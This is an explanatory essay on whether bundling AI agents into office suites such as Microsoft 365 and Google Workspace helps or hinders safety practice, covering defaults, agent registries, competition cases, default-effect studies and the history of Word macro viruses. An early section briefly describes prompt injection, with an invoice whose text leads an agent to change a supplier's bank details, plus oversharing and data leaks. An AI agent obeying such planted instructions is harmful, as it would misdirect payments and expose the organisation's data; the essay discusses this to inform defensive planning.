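# How bundling AI agents into office software affects the adoption of safety practices

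## What does it mean to bundle an agent, and what counts as adopting safety?

An office suite is a set of programs for email, documents, meetings and file storage that a vendor sells together. Two large suites, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, now include AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, data and accounts, rather than only answering questions. Many organisations therefore have agents available to their staff without having chosen one.

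Agents can also do damage, and organisations can take precautions against it. It is an open question whether they take those precautions earlier or later when the agent comes inside software they already own. People who argue about this often mean different things by "bundled", "default" and "safe".

### One ordinary task

Suppose a clerk at a mid-sized company processes supplier invoices that arrive by email. The clerk describes the job in plain words, and from then on an agent scans the inbox, opens the matching purchase order in shared storage, compares the amounts and adds a line to a spreadsheet. Google sells a tool of this sort, Workspace Studio, inside Workspace. According to eWeek's *Google Advances AI Agents With Workplace Studio Launch*, the user states a goal and Google's Gemini 3 model turns it into an agent that can scan emails, extract information and coordinate work across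 connected apps.

All of this happens inside the company's tenant, its separate account and data space within the vendor's cloud service. An administrator, usually someone in IT, sets the tenant's rules, including which features the clerk gets.

Several things can go wrong. Suppose the agent can open whatever the clerk can open, and years ago someone left the salary folder readable by all staff. Nobody noticed because nobody looked, but an agent searching for "payments" may well find it. This is usually called oversharing, which means that files are open to more people than their owners intend. An invoice might also contain text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, such as an order to change a supplier's bank details, which is known as prompt injection. The agent might also copy customer data into a message to an outsider, which data loss prevention rules exist to stop. And the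 clerk may leave the company while the agent stays. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* warns that without an inventory such ownerless agents "persist indefinitely".

Safety practice means that the company lists its agents, limits their access, requires approval, keeps logs, reviews its agents, and removes those nobody needs.

### Bundled does not mean switched on

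A bundled agent comes as part of a suite the organisation already has, while a standalone agent is one that the organisation or an employee decided to get separately. Bundling is different from the feature default, which is whether the agent works before anyone has made a choice about it, so a bundled agent can ship switched off.

Google (2025) announced that Workspace Studio would be on or off depending on each organisation's existing release preference for new products, which somebody may have set without thinking about agents. When the rollout reached most remaining customers in March 2026, Law (2026) warned in *Is Google Workspace Studio's Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?* that any employee could now build agents on company data without IT's approval. That is true only where the service is on. The administrator still controls who can use it, and according to Google, turning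 it off for a person immediately stops that person's active automations.

Between "off" and "on" there is a range, and what separates the states is what happens if the administrator does nothing:

- Off. The feature stays off until an administrator opts in. Microsoft uses models from the AI company Anthropic in parts of Copilot, its AI assistant, which makes Anthropic a subprocessor: a company that handles customer data on behalf of the vendor the customer has a contract with. For tenants in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association, Microsoft set this arrangement to off.
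- On with an opt-out. The feature works until an administrator stops it. Microsoft enables agents by default in every tenant with Copilot licences, and administrators can disable or block them.
- Off at first, then on after a notice period. Most commercial customers outside Europe got a new switch for Anthropic's models on 8 December 2025, with the models due to go live on 7 January 2026, according to the notice copied in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*. That is thirty days, with the year-end holidays in the middle.
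- On with no opt-out. Two Microsoft research tools, Researcher and Analyst, come close. Microsoft treats them as part of the core Copilot chat, outside the agent settings, although its other governance controls still apply to them.

Defaults can also change. European tenants started 2026 with Anthropic's models off. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) suggested this was probably because Anthropic processes the data in the United States. A later notice, copied in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, introduced a narrower setting for the office programs, which was to be on from 4 May 2026 unless the administrator changed it. The notice listed EU and UK tenants among those affected, so an administrator in Paris who wanted to keep the models off in those programs would have had to act that spring.

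### Feature defaults and safeguard defaults

"On by default" can be criticism or praise, depending on whether it describes a feature or a safeguard. A feature default determines whether a capability works before anyone has made a choice about it, and a safeguard default determines the same for a protection. For example, a feature is on by default if the clerk can build an invoice agent on the first morning. A safeguard is on by default if the tenant logs every action of that agent from the first morning, or if a rule already keeps it out of the salary folder. Vendors set the two defaults separately, so four combinations are possible.

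| | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on | Agents can spread at once, with some protection already working | Agents can spread at once, and protection waits until somebody acts |
| Feature off | Agents wait for a decision, and protection is ready when it comes | Agents and protection both wait for a decision |

Critics of bundling usually have the top right cell in mind, while defenders usually have the top left, so they may disagree only about which cell a given product is in.

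A single change can move both defaults. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based charges for small-business Copilot licences from 1 December 2026, with an automatic ceiling of 4,000 credits per user per month. Whoever manages the account can set the limit to zero. The risk there is a large bill rather than a leak, but here too a feature and a limit on it are turned on together.

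There is some reason to expect features to arrive ready for use more often than safeguards do. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them Microsoft staff, discuss a common protocol through which agents reach tools and data, and conclude that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not". A technical description can specify what a tool does and how to call it, but not whether a given call by a given employee fits the organisation's policy. Enterprise use therefore still relies on local isolation, auditing and approval. This is a perspective paper with no measurements, but its reasoning also applies to office software. Google or Microsoft can give every customer an agent that reads spreadsheets, but neither can know which of a customer's spreadsheets a particular clerk should not see.

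This argument doesn't apply to every safeguard, because logging and keeping a list of agents require hardly any local knowledge. When an employee builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, Microsoft automatically lists the agent and records its activity. So a vendor can supply some safeguards complete, but the customer has to finish others.

### Three levels of safety adoption

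"This company has adopted agent safety" can mean that a control exists, that somebody has configured it, or that harm has decreased. Vendors mostly report that controls exist, but the outcome everyone cares about is harm.

A control exists when the tenant offers it, though the tenant may offer only part of it. An administrator with the right role can view all the company's agents, including the clerk's, without a specific licence, but Microsoft requires one to restrain them with access policies.

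A control is configured when somebody has fitted it to the organisation and keeps it up to date. Tony Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that tenants were unprepared when Microsoft launched Copilot in March 2023. Old files had piled up for years, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle", and confidential documents stayed confidential largely because nobody could find them. Redmond thinks the tools are far better now, but his article lists jobs that administrators still have to do, such as tightening access to stored files and limiting what the AI can reach. Microsoft's dashboard gives administrators running counts of agents without owners, requests awaiting approval and agents at risk, but an agent without an owner stays that way until somebody assigns one.

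Harm falls when fewer salary files leak and fewer payments go to the wrong account. Good configuration may not get a company there. The rules may cover the wrong data. Strict rules may push employees towards software the organisation has not approved, which is unsanctioned use, or shadow IT. Or the agents may simply multiply faster than the protection improves. Suppose a company has 100 agents and 3 per cent of them cause an incident in a year: three incidents. It then tightens its controls and the rate drops to 2 per cent, but by now it has 200 agents, and it gets four. Each agent is safer and the company is worse off. (The numbers are invented; the pattern is the thing to watch for.)

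Conversely, if the vendor repairs a flaw for all its customers at once, harm may decrease at a company whose administrator did nothing. That would count in favour of bundling, though it would be odd to call it a safety practice by the company.

One published figure illustrates how easy it is to confuse these levels. On its July 2026 results call, Microsoft (2026) said that Purview, its compliance product, had audited (that is, recorded) over 50 billion Copilot interactions, up nearly 360 per cent in a year. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) dismissed the figure as a measure of customer value, and it is not much better as a measure of safety. It is good evidence that a logging control exists and runs at scale, but not that anyone reads the logs or catches anything in them.

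### Compared with what?

Organisations without a bundled agent would usually get one another way, so bundling should be compared with the same organisations opting in to standalone agents. Suppose there were two copies of the clerk's company. In one, the agent builder is in the suite's menu. In the other, the finance director signs a contract with a firm that sells invoice agents, or the clerk opens a free account and tells no one. After two years, which company would have the better list of agents, tighter permissions and fewer accidents?

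Measuring the effect of bundling means comparing outcomes for the same company with a bundled agent and with one it bought separately. Firms that seek out an agent probably differ from firms that wait for one to appear in their office software, perhaps in having a security team that asks questions. Any gap in safety practices between standalone vendors' customers and ordinary suite users may therefore reflect differences between the firms rather than how they got the agent.

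The effect of bundling also depends on whether it replaces something like the finance director's contract or the clerk's free account. It could easily make practice worse if it mostly displaces contracts that a security team would have vetted, but it would take little to improve on secret accounts. Some companies would have had no agents without the bundle, so it brings them the risk along with whatever protection it includes. Most of the evidence on these points is indirect, because the same company can't be observed both with and without the bundle.

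### How many seats, how many agents

Microsoft reported "over 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats" on the July call, up from 15 million in January, as Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. A seat is a licence for one person. The July total was roughly one in fifteen Microsoft 365 seats, though the exact share depends on the estimate of the installed base. Redmond put it at about 6.75 per cent, while Microsoft 365 for IT Pros had earlier calculated 6.47 per cent of an estimated 464 million seats. Against the 470 million in the headline of Redmond (2026), *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, the same 30 million would be about 6.4 per cent. According to Millward, Microsoft gave no newer Copilot user count in October.

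Paid seats are an awkward measure of bundling, because somebody decided to pay for them. As Foley pointed out, the count also leaves out subscribers who use only Copilot Chat. Moreover, a customer who bought a chat assistant in January 2026 had a rather different product by the summer. In June Microsoft made Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks, generally available within Copilot, and in July it added usage-based charges for it. Microsoft also said that the time from deployment to monthly use by more than 80 per cent of a customer's users had fallen from months to days. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, administrators who plan to clean up permissions after launch have very little time.

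The second figure is larger and harder to interpret. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, the agent management product it launched in May. The total in July was nearly 40 million across "tens of thousands of companies", an average of 400 or more per company.

Agents are often registered without anyone filling in a form. Those built in Copilot Studio enter the registry when they are created, and Microsoft presents the absence of manual registration and agent-by-agent administrator approval as an advantage. Agents are instead approved under general policies set beforehand, and only listing one in the company-wide catalogue requires a further step. Practical 365 found that agents employees build for themselves appear in the inventory as "shared agents" even if their makers never shared them.

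Registration also doesn't show that an agent is being used. Microsoft counts active users and hours of running time separately from the registry total, which includes agents built by Microsoft, by partners and by the customer, and some drafts. Its definition of an agent covers "tasks or interactions", which is broad enough to include something that mainly answers questions about a folder of documents. If the 50 million figure follows the same rules, one agent built by Microsoft may be counted once for every tenant that has it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked how many agents in the July total were doing useful work and how many were experiments.

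The 50 million figure is evidence that one control, the list of agents, exists and is on by default for a great many agents. The list is useful because a company cannot review agents it does not know about. But the company still has to do the review, and Microsoft said in the same announcement that the scale raises the questions of who owns each agent and what risk it carries. According to Microsoft, the registry also includes shadow agents discovered in the tenant and can take in agents from other vendors' platforms, so the total combines bundled and standalone agents and cannot settle how they compare.

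## Why would bundling change how much safety work gets done?

Vendors put agents into office suites for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety. Most customers will probably leave the agent's settings alone, and they bear much of the damage when something goes wrong. However, a large vendor can build a protection once and give it to millions of people, some of whom would otherwise have used an agent with no protection.

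### Why vendors bundle

Bundling evens out differences in what customers will pay, an effect known as demand pooling. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $20 a month per employee for a writing assistant and $5 for a tool that summarises meetings, while a sales firm would pay up to $5 for the writing assistant and $20 for the meeting tool. If the vendor charges $20 for each tool, each firm buys only one, and the vendor earns $40 a month for every two employees, one at each firm. If it sells the pair for $25, both firms buy the pair and it earns $50.

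*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) showed that this gets easier as the bundle grows, because each customer's odd likes and dislikes average out. The result depends on an extra copy costing the vendor almost nothing. That is true of a spreadsheet program but less true of an agent, which uses computing time for every task. This may be why Microsoft gives many customers a chat assistant with the suite but charges by usage for the longer tasks in Cowork.

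Distribution is also cheap for the vendor, which already has the contract, the user accounts and the menu where the agent will appear. A start-up has to find a buyer at every company and get through a purchasing process. In a June submission to the UK competition regulator, Anonymous Provider of AI Services (2026) complained that Microsoft includes the web version of Copilot Chat at no extra cost with the vast majority of its enterprise office licences. The company argued that the free chat steers customers towards the paid licence, which lets Copilot answer from their own emails and meetings. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the mechanism is plausible.

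The third motive is defence. If employees did most of their work through another firm's agent, which read their mail and wrote their documents for them, the suite would become little more than storage. The same submission quotes the European Commission's finding, in an earlier case about Microsoft Teams, that Microsoft had pursued a "defensive leveraging strategy" to protect its core programs. By contrast, ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, argued in *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that Microsoft's position is hardly entrenched, and listed AI-based rivals for word processing, spreadsheets, slides and email. But if those rivals are as serious a threat as ITIF thinks, Microsoft has even more reason to put its own agent in front of customers first.

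### What competition authorities have objected to

The closest precedent is Teams, Microsoft's program for messaging and video meetings. Microsoft included Teams by default in its business suites from launch. Slack, a rival, complained, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. According to *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, the Commission's preliminary view was that Microsoft had tied Teams to its dominant office programs since at least April 2019. This gave Teams an advantage in distribution, and rivals' products also worked less well with Word and Outlook. Microsoft began selling some suites without Teams during the investigation, but the Commission thought this insufficient.

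The Commission closed the case in September 2025 by accepting binding commitments from Microsoft, without formally concluding that it had broken the law. Microsoft must offer European customers suites without Teams at a lower price, let customers with long-term licences switch to them, make key functions work with competing tools, and let customers take their Teams data elsewhere. After rivals and customers commented on a first draft, Microsoft increased the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50 per cent. The commitments last seven years, or ten for the parts on interoperability and data, and an independent trustee monitors them. If Microsoft breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without having to prove an infringement.

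The commitments are now in their second year. Microsoft's *Evolving our productivity offerings* extended the new prices to customers worldwide from 1 November 2025. The price differences can be small. For example, one frontline-worker suite, which the commitments didn't cover, costs €1.00 less without Teams.

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over what it told consumers when it added Copilot to home subscriptions. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they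 had started to cancel. The ACCC believes many would have chosen it had they known.

Microsoft has since filed its defence, and the court had not ruled when the law firm Maddocks reviewed the case in July 2026. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), Microsoft accepts that its two emails to subscribers and its blog post did not mention the Classic plan. It argues that the plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were leaving, and that delivering new features as they become available is "the essence of a subscription software model". Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with this defence, because it explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why it didn't tell subscribers about the cheaper plan.

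The case doesn't cover business subscriptions, and a finding against Microsoft would not directly change what companies get. But Microsoft's argument still matters to them. If a subscriber has agreed in advance to whatever the vendor adds, an agent arrives as just another update, and nobody has to decide to take it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating whether Microsoft misled home subscribers in much the way the ACCC alleges (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, July 2026). Separately, in October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. The CMA also plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms (Woollacott, *Microsoft’s business software practices under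 scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026).

### Would unbundling help safety?

The authorities brought these cases over price, choice and competition, not because an agent had leaked information. Security came up mostly as a possible reason for leaving bundles alone. In *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, the CMA accepted that tight integration can have legitimate security benefits and asked how any new rules could balance openness against security and privacy.

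"Unbundling" covers several remedies, and they would affect safety differently.

If the vendor prices the agent separately, as in the Teams case, the customer has to decide whether to buy it, and a security team may get to ask questions. But a company that keeps the full suite gets the same settings as before, so separate pricing does not make it any safer. And if a company declines the agent, an employee may open a free account somewhere else.

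A rule on defaults would act more directly. The CMA is considering whether "pre-enabled functionality" steers users towards Microsoft's products. If a regulator required agents to start switched off, customers would keep the vendor's controls and gain time to prepare. Staff might still use unsanctioned agents, though an administrator could turn on the official one when staff asked for one.

Interoperability is the hardest to judge. The anonymous AI company wants outside agents to get the same access to a customer's emails, files and meetings as Copilot has. That would give more agents from more companies access to sensitive data. However, the company also asks that permissions, security and user authentication work equally well for outside agents, and says they currently appear not to. This complaint is about unfair competition, but it also implies that the bundled agent has a safety advantage.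 Some of that advantage may exist only because Microsoft hasn't made the same controls available to others. If it did, customers could choose a standalone agent without giving up much protection.

A good remedy for safety would probably let a company refuse or replace the agent and still have one set of permissions and one set of logs. The Teams commitments weren't designed for this, and it is unclear whether the UK's rules would be.

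### What people do with defaults

All of this depends on customers tending to keep what they are given. The best-known evidence comes from pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its retirement savings plan. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new staff automatically unless they opted out, and put 3 per cent of their pay in a low-risk fund. The plan's other terms were largely the same for both groups.

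By mid-1999, 86 per cent of the automatically enrolled employees were in the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change, even though the earlier group had longer to sign up. Most of the automatically enrolled savers also kept both the 3 per cent rate and the default fund, a combination that very few employees had chosen for themselves. The default brought many more people into the plan, but some of them would probably have saved more if they had had to pick a rate.

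Something similar could happen with safeguards. If a vendor turns on basic logging for everyone, far more companies will have logs. But a company that would have written careful rules for its own data may decide that the vendor has already taken care of this.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors, and varied only the default. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 per cent stayed in, and when they had to choose with no default, 79 per cent said yes. The opt-out figure was close to what people chose when they had to think about it, so the opt-in rule kept the numbers down.

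"Do Defaults Save Lives?" also compared organ donation across European countries. In the four where people had to opt in, between about 4 and 28 per cent had consented to donate. In the seven with an opt-out rule, between 86 and nearly 100 per cent had. Yet actual donations were only about 16 per cent higher under opt-out rules, after adjusting for other differences between the countries. Donation also depends on hospitals, families and transplant staff, and changing a form does little about those. Similarly, a default can quickly fill a register of AI agents while reducing incidents much less.

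These two studies are famous partly because their effects are so large. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies covering 73,675 people and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is big for this kind of research. An effect of that size could raise uptake of an option from 50 per cent to roughly 75. The results varied widely, and a few studies found no effect or a reverse one. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would be giving up.

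### Do administrators behave like savers?

Most of this research concerns individuals choosing for themselves. Defaults should have less effect on administrators, who are paid to look at settings, get notices about changes and decide for thousands of people at once.

Other things probably strengthen the tendency to keep default settings. A suite has many settings, and at a small firm the administrator may be an office manager with another job to do. Changing a setting may also require a meeting. Administrators are more likely to be blamed for turning an agent off than for leaving it on. If they turn off a popular agent, colleagues complain the same day, but if they leave it on, the salary folder might not leak for years, and then the fault may seem to lie with whoever shared it. A vendor's default can also easily look like expert advice.

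Some evidence suggests that expertise does little to protect people from the influence of defaults. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) studied doctors at a US health system that changed its prescription software to select the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75 to 98 per cent. However, the study only compared prescriptions before and after the change at one organisation, and most doctors had no reason to object to a cheaper equivalent. A default may have less influence on an administrator who thinks an agent is dangerous.

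The Commission also found inertia among organisations. According to the passages the anonymous company quotes from the Teams decision, most customers "tend to centralise on one product over time" and are likely to settle on the one that is already installed and seems free. This finding is about which product companies use and doesn't show whether they change its settings.

It seems reasonable to expect administrators to tend to keep defaults, as savers and patients do, though the effect may not be as large. Their past handling of security settings is more direct evidence. Administrators who keep defaults will leave a safeguard on as readily as a feature, so a great deal depends on which defaults the vendor chose.

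### Reasons to expect more safety

A safety control costs roughly the same to build whether it protects a thousand people or a hundred million. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good logging system costs $10 million to develop and a start-up has 20,000 users. The system would cost the start-up $500 per user. The CMA estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's software at work, and the system would cost about 50 cents per user across that many people. The real gap is smaller because the start-up can buy some of what it needs from others, but a large vendor can still afford protections that a small one can't, and staff to look for flaws that no single customer would find.

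Bundling also helps because the agent can use the suite's existing controls from the first day. Organisations have already given their employees accounts, grouped them by department and set up some way of recording who opens what. According to the CMA, between 20 and 30 million people at UK organisations used Microsoft's suite for managing devices and identities in the company's 2025 financial year, so many companies already have these systems in place. A company that uses a standalone agent has to connect it to those systems, and then remember to disconnect it when the contract ends or an employee leaves.

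Reusing permissions also reuses any mistakes in them, such as the open salary folder, so companies whose files were already in good order benefit most.

Finally, an official agent may replace unofficial ones. Employees with a decent agent in their office software have less reason to paste customer data into a personal AI account, where the company has no logs and can't cut off access. How much unofficial use this prevents is hard to know. If the official agent is worse than a free one, or too restricted to do the job, some employees will use both.

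### Reasons to expect less

Bundling can deliver an agent before a company has prepared for it. A company that buys a standalone agent usually connects it to a few sources of data, perhaps one department's files, and adds more later. A bundled agent can start with access to everything its user can open. The company then has to clean up old permissions, which might have taken months before a planned launch, while people are already using the agent. Some companies will do it anyway, but the work no longer has a deadline, and few people enjoy it.

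Bundling may also remove the point at which a company decides to adopt an agent. Many companies do their safety checks when they buy from a new supplier, which involves a security questionnaire, a legal review of the contract and an argument about whose budget pays. These steps are tedious, but they make somebody responsible. When the agent arrives as an update from a supplier the company approved ten years ago, the company may skip all of these steps. The administrator gets a notice among many others, and if nobody reads it, the company has adopted an agent without anyone having chosen to. A well-run company can fix this by reviewing major new features as it would new suppliers, provided it recognizes which features are major.

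How much safety work gets done may also depend on who pays when a system fails. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because those who could protect them don't suffer when they fail. One of his examples was cash machines. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden fell mostly on the customer, so banks could dismiss complaints and became careless. The American banks suffered less fraud, and spent less on security than the European banks because they spent the money more effectively.

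Anderson also thought that vendors in markets like operating systems, where the leader tends to win nearly the whole market, had good reason to ship early and fix security later. They needed outside developers to write programs for their systems, so they placed few security demands on developers and left users to deal with the problems.

The parallel with agents is fairly close. Microsoft earns money from paid seats and, for some tasks, from usage. If an overshared file leaks, the customer has to answer to its staff, its clients and possibly a regulator. Strict limits would also make the agent less useful at the start, when people decide whether they like it. None of this requires bad faith by the vendor. A team choosing between a permissive default and a cautious one will see the effect on usage within a week, but may never see the leak.

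Vendors bear some of the harm. News coverage of a serious incident names the vendor, and large customers ask hard questions before they renew their contracts. The vendor therefore has the strongest incentive to fix failures that people can trace to its product, such as a flaw that lets a stranger take control of the agent by email. Its incentive is weaker when the customer's own permission settings seem to have caused the failure.

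How well this discipline works depends on whether customers can leave, so the competition dispute matters for safety. The anonymous AI company says that public-sector agreements with Microsoft typically run for at least three years, and that trained staff and shared file formats keep customers from leaving after that. ITIF points to Google's growing share and the number of competing assistants. If ITIF is right, a vendor with careless defaults will lose business, but if the CMA's concern about barriers to switching is right, the vendor will lose little, and the pressure will have to come from regulators or very large customers.

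### A simple count

The arguments on both sides come down to a few numbers. Take 100 similar organisations. Let a be the number of agent deployments that these organisations have approved, and s the share of those with adequate protection. Let u be the number of unsanctioned deployments, which the model assumes have no protection. The number of unprotected deployments is then

U = a(1 − s) + u

Every figure in the example that follows is invented. Suppose first that agents are opt-in. There are 20 approved deployments, half of them protected, and 30 unsanctioned ones:

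U = 20 × 0.5 + 30 = 40

Now suppose the agent comes with the suite, already switched on. Approved deployments, which here include those at companies where nobody objected, rise to 90. Most employees use the official agent, so unsanctioned deployments fall to 5, and U = 90(1 − s) + 5. This is below 40 only if the protected share, s, is above about 61 per cent. If employees keep their own agents as well, and u stays at 30, s has to exceed about 89 per cent.

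| Protected share of approved deployments | U if unsanctioned use falls to 5 | U if it stays at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 70% | 32 | 57 |
| 90% | 14 | 39 |

Under opt-in, U was 40. If protection stays at 50 per cent, bundling raises U in both columns. Even with no unsanctioned use, U would be 45, because there are 70 more approved deployments and half of them are unprotected.

To reach the 61 per cent threshold, organisations that never asked for an agent would have to protect their deployments more often than those that wanted one. Suppose the 20 organisations that would have opted in anyway still protect 10 of their deployments, or 50 per cent. Reaching 61 per cent overall requires 55 protected deployments out of 90, so 45 of the 70 newcomers, or 64 per cent, would need protection. Effort alone seems unlikely to achieve this, but it could happen if the protection were already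 on when the agent arrived and worked well enough without local adjustment. In the 89 per cent case, all 70 newcomers would need protection to break even, since each unprotected newcomer adds to the total without displacing anything.

The comparison also depends on timing. Suppose that under bundling the protected share is 30 per cent in the first year, 60 in the second and 80 in the third, with u at 5 throughout. Then U is 68, 41 and 23. By the third year bundling is clearly better than the opt-in figure of 40. But over the three years together it produces 132 deployment-years without protection, against 120 under opt-in, and its cumulative total falls below opt-in's only in the fourth year. If the vendor had waited a year before switching the agent on, and customers had used that year to prepare, much of the early exposure would have been avoided. Inertia might have kept them from preparing,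 though, if nobody enforced the deadline.

The model does not account for how much damage an unprotected deployment could do. An unsanctioned agent in a free account may see only the files the clerk uploads, whereas a bundled one may reach every file the clerk can open, so an unprotected bundled deployment could do more damage. However, the company can shut off the bundled agent and may not know about the unsanctioned one. The model also treats protection as all or nothing, and leaves out how many agents each deployment contains and how much useful work they do.

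The formula also leaves out failures that hit every customer at once. It assumes the 90 deployments fail separately, but they all run the same vendor's software, and a flaw in that software could expose the protected ones too.

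## What did macro viruses show about a powerful feature shipped switched on?

Microsoft has put a powerful automation tool inside its office programs before. From the mid-1990s, Word users could store a macro, a small program that automates work, inside a document, and the macro could run on the computer of anyone who opened it. Attackers soon exploited this, and Microsoft spent more than 25 years adjusting the protections. In 2016 it gave administrators the option to turn on one protection, and in 2022 it made nearly the same protection the default. Comparing the two releases gives some idea of the difference it makes to turn a protection on by default instead of offering it as an option.

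### Documents that were also programs

In Word 2000, printing only the current page took four mouse clicks, which a user could record as a macro and attach to a single button. The example comes from *Microsoft Office 2000 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Christman, Kolencik and colleagues, 2002), a US National Security Agency guide for people who had to secure the software. Other macros were much more elaborate and linked data across several programs.

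Macros travelled inside the file and could start on events the user hardly noticed, such as the document opening. An attacker could therefore make people run a program by getting them to open a document. The program ran with the user's full privileges, so it could change settings, send information out or delete every file on the disk.

Macros could also copy themselves. Word based its documents on a central template, and a macro that got into the template could spread to every document the person opened or created afterwards. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn’t last!*, an article for the security company Sophos, recalls that one infected file could leave a user with nothing but infected files, each of which could infect the next person who opened it. Macros spread so well partly because the people who received these files usually had Word too.

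### Concept, a warning box and Melissa

Concept, the first malicious macro to spread, appeared in late 1995. It did little more than prove that the idea worked, and according to Ducklin, Microsoft called it a "prank macro".

When a document contained macros, Office 97 showed a warning that let the user open it with macros enabled, open it with them disabled, or not open it. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compared the warnings in successive versions of Office and considered this one pretty clear about the danger.

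Christman and colleagues explained why the warning failed anyway. The same box appeared for every customised document, including ones the user had made, so most warnings were false alarms and people learned to ignore them. Users could also tick an option to turn off all future warnings. Turning them back on took some searching, and administrators could not force anyone to keep them on. Users who disabled a macro could not inspect it from inside the program, so they had to either take a risk or lose whatever the macro did.

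The Melissa virus showed how much damage a Word macro could do. CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, received the first reports on 26 March 1999. According to its advisory (CERT/CC, 1999), the virus spread through Word attachments and exploited no new flaw. The email usually came from somebody the recipient knew, and the virus ran if the recipient opened the attachment with macros enabled. It then lowered Word's security settings, infected the template and mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on it got a copy. Many large sites reported trouble with their mail servers. The virus could also send one of the victim's own documents instead of the original, which could leak confidential text.

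A very small number of careless users can keep such a virus spreading. Suppose 90 per cent of recipients refuse to enable the macro. Of the 50 people who get the email, five still run it, and the virus emails 50 more people from each of their accounts. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and in practice address books overlap and some recipients use different software. Still, a protection that relies on each person's choice can fail even when most people choose well.

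Melissa also depended on the suite. To spread by email, it needed Outlook on the same machine as Word. CERT/CC noted that Outlook only had to be installed, even if the victim read mail in another program. Someone who had never chosen or opened Outlook could therefore still pass the virus on.

Word 2000 had a stronger default. Microsoft told customers worried about Melissa that the default security level, High, allowed only digitally signed macros from trusted sources to run. A digital signature shows who signed a macro and that nobody has altered it since. Word disabled unsigned macros without asking, so a user in a hurry couldn't enable them by clicking through a prompt. Administrators could also choose the trusted sources and stop employees from adding more. As Christman and colleagues warned, a signature doesn't prove that a macro is safe, since its author may have unknowingly signed an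 infected document. Once a user trusted a source, every macro that source signed would run without further warning.

Macro viruses declined in the following years, but it is hard to say how much the new default contributed. Molyett, in *Macro intruders sneaking past Office*, credits users, who had learned to disable macros. Ducklin points to changes that made it harder for a macro in the template to copy itself into clean files. All of this happened around the same time, as companies gradually moved from one version of Office to the next.

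### How one click brought macros back

Office XP and Office 2003 worked much like Office 2000. In Office 2007, Microsoft replaced the pop-up box with a bar above the document, which Dormann presumed was because people had grown tired of pop-ups. Macros stayed off unless the user clicked "Options" and then enabled them on a screen that clearly described the risk. Dormann found this reasonable.

Office 2010 simplified the warning bar, leaving one obvious button, "Enable Content". The bar itself didn't explain what might happen, but users could click the words "Macros have been disabled" to see an explanation. Dormann, a security analyst, called the new design a step backwards. Dormann didn't notice the explanation until an article he was writing about these warnings was nearly finished.

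| Version | What Office did with an unsigned macro from a stranger | What the user had to do to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | Showed a warning box | Choose "Enable Macros" in the box |
| Office 2000 to 2003 | Disabled it | Lower the security level in the menus and reopen the file |
| Office 2007 | Disabled it and showed a bar | Click "Options", then enable it on a screen that described the risk |
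| Office 2010 and 2013 | Disabled it and showed a bar | Click "Enable Content" |
| Office after the 2022 change | Blocked it if the file came from the internet | Remove the file's internet mark in its properties |

Every version of Office from Office 2000 onwards turned off macros from strangers by default. But the protection was far weaker in Office 2010 than in Office 2000, because users could undo it with one click and no thought. A safeguard's strength therefore depends on who can turn it off and how easily, as well as on whether it is on.

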